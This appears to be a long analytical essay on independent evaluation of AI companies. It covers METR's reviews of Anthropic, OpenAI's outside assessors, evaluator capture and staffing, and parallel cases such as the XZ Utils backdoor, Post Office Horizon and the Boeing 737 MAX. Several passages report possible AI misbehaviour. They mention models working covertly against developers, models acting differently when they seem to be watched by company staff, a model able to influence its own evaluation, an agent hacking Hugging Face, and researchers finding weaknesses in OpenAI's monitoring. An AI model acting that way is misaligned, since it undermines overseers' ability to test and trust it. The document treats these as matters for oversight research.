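Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had drawn this distinction six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and decide for themselves what it means. Publishing evidence also lets them see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in its report on an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The November assessment fell well short of it.

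### What Anthropic's public report left out

On the same day, METR published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had released in August. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

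The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have taken it to mean something like 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed them better. Anyone could understand the problem once METR had pointed it out, but no outsider, however expert, could have noticed it, because it lay in the difference between a published document and a private one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for acceleration from automated R&D, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

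That warning reached the public almost four months after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it would by then have made progress that used to take more than seven months. An evaluator who only reviews finished risk reports will therefore fall further behind as research speeds up, which is a good argument for having one inside the company.

### OpenAI's four agreements

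On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they don't get the employee-level access Altman had promised. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

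METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. METR can choose what to investigate and test copies of the model saved during training, but this first phase covers only that run. The two organisations also plan to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. METR's *Updates* records that a METR staff member and a researcher from Redwood Research had already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

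Goodfire, the interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer without doing much to hold OpenAI to account. The fourth assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab.

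Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending a team of six for four months. It will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers.
- Strong attempts to provoke such behaviour do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

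Stating the claims in advance helps non-specialists, who can later ask which ones were refuted. The third claim is easier to test than the fourth because one clear case would refute it. The fourth concerns reasoning that may not have occurred yet, so Apollo will have to argue from tests of similar reasoning.

Cotra doubts that verifying companies' claims should be the priority. She argues that most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute, that no company's claims cover all the important questions, and that evaluators should mainly produce new evidence. Apollo's claims are more precise than most, but a list can still leave out an important danger, so an evaluator needs some time to look for problems that aren't on it.

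Apollo may publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's remark that her team switched off a monitor for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

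This could be a serious handicap. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because someone with a million documents and nobody to explain them "can't get anything done". A rule that stops Apollo from repeating gossip as fact is reasonable, but some of the most important things an employee knows may never have been written down.

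| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, for six people | Selected models, data, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
| Independence | METR takes no payment but uses free computing; Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement | OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed each scope; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
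| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose whether this mattered | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Consequences of a bad finding | Publicity; Anthropic decides what to do | Publicity; OpenAI decides what to do |

The last row is the weakest for both companies, because neither arrangement obliges the company to act on what the evaluators find.

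### Disputes about independence

Chiodo expects embedded evaluators to lose their impartiality because they get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and end up having to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators come to see things as the company does. She also expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

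In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR was never independent enough to be described as captured. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that about 35 people can't monitor a company with thousands of employees, and that METR's staff know Anthropic can ask them to leave.

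Others object to METR's ideology. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials say that the field is small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to test those companies' models.

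These two complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at the company may understate a danger, and one who has feared AI catastrophe for years may overstate it. Readers can't assume that the errors cancel out, but they can ask whether each finding is more likely to understate the danger or overstate it.

METR says on its website that it will reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Donations fund it, and it has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it shouldn't need to please a company to survive.

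Companies give METR free use of their models, and Gyges values this access in the millions of dollars. The objection has some force because, although an evaluator needs a company's model to test it, METR also uses the free computing for its own research and engineering, and it could now pay for that use itself. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes being unable to prove that anyone intended the money for METR.

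The best evidence for the critics comes from METR, which ran a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good working relationships affected the assessment's design and some decisions during it. METR contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any company could also withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information.

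When companies withdraw silently, the published results can mislead readers even if every word is true. If ten companies take part, four have a serious problem, and two of those four withdraw, the public sees eight companies, two with a problem, and concludes that the rate is 25% rather than 40%. The four companies in METR's trial all stayed, but readers could be sure of that only because METR named them.

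METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and the November review was also critical. But capture may happen slowly, and the six staff had only just been given desks at the company.

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, and also people from METR and Transluce, who have an interest in the demand for evaluators. The letter sets five conditions:

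1. Evaluators control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as security and intellectual property.
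4. The company can't retaliate, and evaluators have funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

METR's position at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, and its donations go a long way towards meeting the fourth. The third is harder to judge, because only people who have seen the redacted evidence know whether the redactions protect critical interests. OpenAI, with four organisations, does better on the second condition but falls short of the fifth. The signatories want standards bodies or governments to turn such conditions into enforceable rules, which would also answer the complaint that a company can change its mind.

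Even an evaluator who meets all five conditions may get a misleading view of the model. In August researchers at Transluce reported that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who the user seems to be, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. An evaluator who works through an employee's account might therefore see more cautious behavior than other users would. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

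### What a non-specialist can learn from such a report

A minister with no technical training can still learn a lot from METR's November reports. She should read the statement about redactions first, because it shows how much she would be relying on evidence that other scientists can examine and how much on METR's word.

She can then give critical findings more weight than reassuring ones. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, which gives it a reason to soften criticism, so its finding that the August report gave too low an impression is fairly strong evidence. Its agreement that the July models posed little risk is weaker evidence, but it still has some value because METR had refused to endorse a similar conclusion in May. The finding that research has sped up is in between. Amodei had already said so, and it makes the company's technology sound impressive.

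The minister also needs to check what a conclusion covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks and ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Planning for exactly double the speed may leave her badly unprepared if the true figure is closer to triple.

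A second evaluator would help, but the benefit is limited if both work from the same records. Suppose a company's logs capture 90% of its models' misbehaviour, and each of two evaluators independently finds 80% of what is in the logs. Together they find 96% of it, or about 86% of all the misbehaviour. Adding more evaluators could never raise that above 90%. To find the rest, some evaluators need to run their own tests instead of reading the company's logs.

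If a company won't publish some of its evidence, a government could send in a second team to read the unredacted version and say whether they reach the same conclusion, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The company could also agree to release the evidence after two years, when it would be of little use to rivals. Other scientists could then judge how well METR had interpreted it, and the minister could check that track record before relying on METR's next report.

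## How few specialists are too few

A government that wants a second team to read the unredacted version of METR's report has to find people who could do METR's job but don't work for METR or Anthropic, and there may not be many. A group of specialists can be too small to get through its work or to replace the people who leave. Its members can also be so alike, or so closely connected, that they don't catch one another's mistakes.

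Hiring doesn't always solve all of these problems. If a regulator recruits fifty people who learned to test AI from the same professor, it can do more work and keep working after a few resignations. But if the professor overlooked some danger, all fifty may overlook it too, and a minister will learn little from their agreement.

### The truck factor

A software project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose sudden loss, whether to a truck accident or another job, would leave it struggling to continue. Python, now one of the most popular programming languages, had a truck factor of one in 1994. That year, a user reported that people at a meeting had objected to using it because it depended so heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

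Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate this number from the record of who changed which file. For each file, their program gives every contributor a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes that person has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. Anyone who scores more than 75% of the file's highest score counts as an author, meaning someone who could maintain it. Suppose Ann creates a file and changes it five times, and Ben then changes it twenty times. Ann scores 4.23, which is 71% of Ben's 6.00, so Ben is now the only author. This is reasonable, since Ann might no longer know the file well.

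The program then removes the author with the most files and repeats this until the remaining authors cover fewer than half of all the files. The truck factor is the number of people removed. If Ann is the only author of 40 files, Ben of 35 and Carla of 25, removing Ann leaves 60% of the files covered and removing Ben as well leaves 25%, so the truck factor is two.

Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found that 45 projects had a truck factor of one and 42 had a truck factor of two, so about two-thirds depended on one or two people. Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had the highest, at 57.

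The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether losing these people would cause trouble. Of the 57 projects whose developers gave a clear answer, 30 had developers who agreed at least partly. Developers from the other 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else could take over. PocketHub had already lost its only main author and was almost inactive. Homebrew-Cask had also lost its main author but was doing fine, and one developer credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. A low truck factor is a warning that a project may fail, and good documentation makes failure less likely.

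The estimate also depends heavily on what one counts. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had added, and two when they left the recipes out. An AI regulator could similarly overestimate its truck factor by counting all its staff. If it employs forty people but only one knows how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its truck factor for that task is one. It should work out the number separately for each essential task.

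Newcomers could take over these projects partly because anyone can read the code. But AI companies keep secret most of what they know about training their models. If the few people who understand how a company trained a model all leave for a rival, no outsider can take over their work.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing data that comes with most versions of Linux. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2022, when users complained about slow progress, he replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending him useful improvements since 2021. Other accounts, which now look fake, pressed Collin to share control. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the program.

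Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a back door that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in the project's public files, disguised as test data, but that only the packaged releases gave users the compromised program. Someone who looked through the public files would have noticed nothing wrong.

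Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door by accident. While preparing to measure the speed of other software, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a message to a security mailing list. Most widely used versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new releases.

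Collin had too much work and nobody to replace him, so it was hard for him to turn down help. Jia Tan's arrival would have made the project look safer to anyone who counted its maintainers, because the truck factor depends on who knows the code, regardless of their intentions. The damage might also have spread further. In a reply to Freund's message, Delalande (2024) hoped that recent changes to Linux itself involving Jia Tan would now get extra scrutiny.

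The case is only partly reassuring. Freund, a stranger to the project, caught the attack within five weeks of the first bad release, but he was not looking for one, and a more careful attacker might not have slowed the logins. He could trace the delay to the code because XZ Utils was open to everyone. A hospital engineer who notices that the scan reader has become slightly slower can usually only report it to the company that makes it.

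### Where AI specialists work

According to Stanford HAI, about 63% of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to work in industry, 32% stayed in academia and fewer than 5% joined a government. The number of new doctorates rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and academia accounted for all of that growth. Governments can ask academics for advice, but few academics have access to the internal workings of AI companies.

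| Organisation | People | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Companies agree to it |
| US centre for testing AI (CAISSI) | Small teams, with $10 million a year | Companies agree to it |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, of whom 36 evaluate the most advanced models | The law requires it |
| METR | About 35 staff | Companies agree to it |
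| Apollo Research | Six people at OpenAI for four months | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Anthropic | Thousands of employees | It builds them |

Staff counts for these groups vary. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, while The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees in total. The institute's figure is more plausible, because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, 90 of them technical. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the EU unit that evaluates advanced models, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes an official figure of over 40.

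Evaluators don't need as many people as the companies they examine, because many of those companies' employees work in sales or customer support. METR's November assessment of Anthropic offers one way to judge whether the EU has enough evaluators. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. A unit of 36 people who each work 46 weeks a year could do about 60 assessments of that size. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the unit could assess each one about twice a year. But METR's assessment covered only one question, and the EU's staff also have to write guidance and investigate incidents.

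Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the office's safety and compliance units need at least 200 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the compliance unit and the unit for the most advanced models have 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

Low pay makes hiring difficult. Transformer found EU job adverts offering between $55,000 and $120,000. The UK institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn over $1 million, more than five times the UK maximum. The EU office can hire only EU citizens, and the American centre only US citizens, while the UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. This may partly explain why the UK institute has grown faster.

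People who take a large pay cut may not stay long. Some staff at the UK institute described their jobs to The New York Times as a "tour of duty". Suppose an institute has 100 specialists who stay for two years on average, and a new recruit needs six months to become useful. Fifty people leave every year, and 25 of the 100 are still learning the job at any given time. If they stayed for four years, only about 12 would be learning, so the institute would have about 12 more trained specialists without adding a post.

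The American centre has had trouble keeping even its leaders. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its director lost the job within days of starting in April and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre still has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. NIST, its parent standards agency, describes the centre's teams as small and says companies work with it voluntarily.

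More staff would not help an evaluator that can't get access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute has no legal power to demand that access. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

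### How dependence on industry shapes research

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI. Capture can happen without bribery, and *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) also counts cultural capture as a form of it, which Lilian Edwards expects to affect embedded evaluators.

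In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and many of the experts probably knew one another. But the interviews suggest that companies have the most influence early, when people decide which problems are worth discussing.

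Published research also offers some evidence of this. In 2025 Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. They also found large gaps in research on medical use and addictive features. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that the field overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills, and links the field's current priorities to company-led initiatives.

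This doesn't show that companies suppressed anything. A company naturally studies problems that its own researchers can solve before a release, and those may be the most dangerous problems. But the effect on the public can be much the same as suppression. If a company gives fifty university teams free use of its models and renews access only for work it finds useful, after five years every published result may be true, and yet nobody may have studied whether the product is addictive.

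Future jobs can have a similar influence. An evaluator who hopes to earn five times as much at an AI company next year has a reason to describe its failed test as "an area for improvement". A government can forbid its staff to own shares in AI companies, but stopping them from thinking about their next employer is harder. The government could make them wait a year before joining a company they have evaluated, and pay them during that year so that the rule doesn't drive good people away.

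Computing power is less of a problem in Britain, where the institute has priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion. But the institute still needs the companies' models to run on them.

Specialists who never work for a company can still make the same mistakes if they use the same tools. The UK institute publishes a free program called Inspect for testing AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. This saves money and makes results easier to compare. But if Inspect had a bug that marked some dangerous answers as safe, evaluators in several countries could repeat the error and take their agreement as confirmation. The code is public, but that helps only if someone checks it. It would be sensible for at least one evaluator to repeat the most important tests with separately written software.

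### Can specialists learn enough outside the companies?

These ties may be impossible to avoid. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and much of what they know about doing it is unpublished. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that writing good rules takes people who understand in detail how companies train and deploy models. The UK institute's chief technology officer came from OpenAI and its chief scientist from Google DeepMind. If the government had refused to hire people from AI companies, the institute would have had fewer conflicts of interest but might have found fewer faults.

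This argument is strong for questions about training but weaker for questions about what a model does and whom it harms. A doctor can judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous without having worked in Silicon Valley. The institute has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, although, as The New York Times reports, its researchers don't receive information about how companies train the top ones.

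A former employee's knowledge of how a company trains its models goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023 may be independent by now but know little about how it trains its current models. A government that wants current knowledge has to keep hiring people who have just left the companies, and they have the closest ties to their former employers. Evaluators embedded in the companies are a partial solution, because they can learn current methods without taking a company's salary.

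Financial ties are easier to deal with than friendships or habits of thought. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few people would make that sacrifice, so a government that strictly bans owning shares will lose some good candidates. The ban is probably still worth having for people who lead evaluations, because the public can't be expected to trust a safety verdict from someone who could get rich from it.

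### When AI does the specialists' work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It can also write most of the code for evaluators, so a small team can run far more tests than it could a few years ago. This eases the staff shortage, but it may leave fewer people who know how to do the work without AI.

In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Only some could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster either. Those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write all the code. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure effects over a career.

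Experienced people may lose skills as well. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the tool and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. But a drop of a fifth among experienced doctors is worrying, and evaluators who let AI read a model's outputs for them could similarly become worse at spotting problems.

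AI also helps to test new AI models, and sometimes a model helps to test itself. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing the model and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad goals could use such work to influence its own evaluation.

An AI model with no bad intentions may still judge other models poorly. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. An institute that replaces ten human reviewers with ten AI models may therefore review more work but get something closer to one opinion.

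Evaluators can keep the benefits of AI while doing some of the work by hand. Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 records of a model's behaviour and flags 200 as suspicious. If the staff read only those 200, they will find the false alarms but not the cases the grader missed. If they also read 300 of the other 9,800, picked at random, and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged records contain a problem that a careful person would notice. At 20 minutes a record, this takes 100 hours. Junior staff can do much of it alongside someone experienced, which is how they learn what a problem looks like. A team of six could do this for its most important tests, though probably not for all of them.

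## When specialists' knowledge does not reach those who decide

An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault in an AI system has to tell someone who can act on it. Sometimes a specialist knows that a system is faulty, but the person making a decision that depends on the system working properly does not. For example, a judge may jail someone on a computer's evidence while the engineers who maintain the computer know that it makes mistakes.

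Failing to pass on specialists' knowledge is different from a case in which nobody knew. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. Engineers had badly underestimated this danger, and investigators confirmed it only by putting a whole fuselage in a water tank and raising and lowering the pressure until it burst. Better communication could not have saved the passengers, though more testing could have. A failure to pass on knowledge is also different from a case in which the decision-maker heard the warning and went ahead anyway.

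### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim also decided what evidence to give the defence.

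Fujitsu's support engineers kept a log of known errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. One bug could remove a discrepancy from a branch's own figures but leave it in the Post Office's central ones. It is the first Horizon fault listed in the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). In 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss this bug, which had hit about 60 branches. According to the meeting notes, they worried that branches would lose confidence in Horizon if the news got out, and that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures.

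Some Fujitsu engineers could add or change transactions in a branch's accounts from their own office, without the subpostmaster knowing. In the original version of Horizon, such a change could look like the subpostmaster's own work. The Post Office denied for years that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely.

Subpostmasters who rang the helpline were often told that nobody else was having such problems. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. The Post Office's lawyers had received a report on the new bug a few days earlier but did not give it to her defence. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

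The law made it harder for defendants like her to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought this rule was burdensome and did little good, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. For Horizon, much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's error log, which the defendants had never seen.

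The presumption can mislead a court even when the computer is nearly always right. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 monthly accounts a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 accounts, and theft causes a real shortfall in one of every 2,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls and 60 real ones a year. The software gets 99.9% of accounts right, but two-thirds of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are software errors.

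In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The engineer later told a public inquiry that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office stopped most of its prosecutions soon after receiving the advice, but people already convicted did not learn of it until 2020.

### How the High Court got at the facts

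The truth came out mainly because 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. One of them had complained about unexplained shortfalls, and her member of parliament had asked for a full investigation. At the first main trial of the *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge found that this investigation seemed to have consisted only of Fujitsu saying there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

The second trial, in 2019, was about Horizon itself, and the judge had far better evidence than the criminal courts had. The Post Office had to hand over Fujitsu's error log, which it had at first resisted disclosing, and a very large number of fault reports. An independent expert for each side examined them. Computer Weekly reports that two insiders were also very useful witnesses. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had already blown the whistle. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect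 for Horizon, testified for the Post Office, but his evidence damaged its case so badly that its lawyers attacked his accuracy.

In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also sent prosecutors a file on the evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases.

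In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), conclude that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence from both experts and witnesses. This is good advice, but only for people who can afford to follow it. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million to share, or a little over £20,000 each.

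The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. That law left out about 100 people whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes slow progress in reviewing their cases.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office had kept up the fiction that the system's data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard that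 tracks the inquiry's recommendations.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a replacement to the Ministry of Justice. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and how its operator manages them. If the disclosure suggested a problem, that party would have to prove that the record was reliable. The ministry did not open a public call for evidence on the presumption until January 2025. Reform is difficult partly because courts see text messages and breathalyser readings every day, and demanding full proof each time would slow trials drastically. The group's proposal largely avoids this by requiring proof only when the disclosure suggests a problem.

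### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Horizon case, the courts depended on a company that was also the prosecutor. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that new airliners are safe, depended on Boeing, a company it was regulating. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft to about 1,500 Boeing employees, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. The employees were supposed to represent the FAA in this work, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

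The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and then do so again. It measured the wing's angle to the air with a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

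A 2020 report by a US House committee and reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general later established who had known what.

| Fact | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS had become much more powerful | Boeing's engineers and the FAA's flight-test staff | Key FAA certification engineers, and the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed |
| A Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing staff, including some who were acting for the FAA | The FAA |
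| A warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing, from August 2017 | The FAA and the airlines, until after the first crash |
| MCAS existed | Boeing and the FAA | Most of the pilots who flew the MAX |

The first row shows that information can get lost even inside a regulator. The FAA's training staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful. The Boeing pilot who had asked for the omission later told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either.

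On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots tried to counteract the software without knowing what it was, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157.

In December 2018, before the second crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. So while the first crash was largely a failure of communication for the FAA, the second followed from its decision to accept a known risk.

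Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, the FAA approves each of the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with these employees' work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms had made retaliation against them harder but not impossible, because managers could still affect their pay. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do this again, but only in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare its own inspectors' findings with Boeing's.

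### What stopped the information, and what helps

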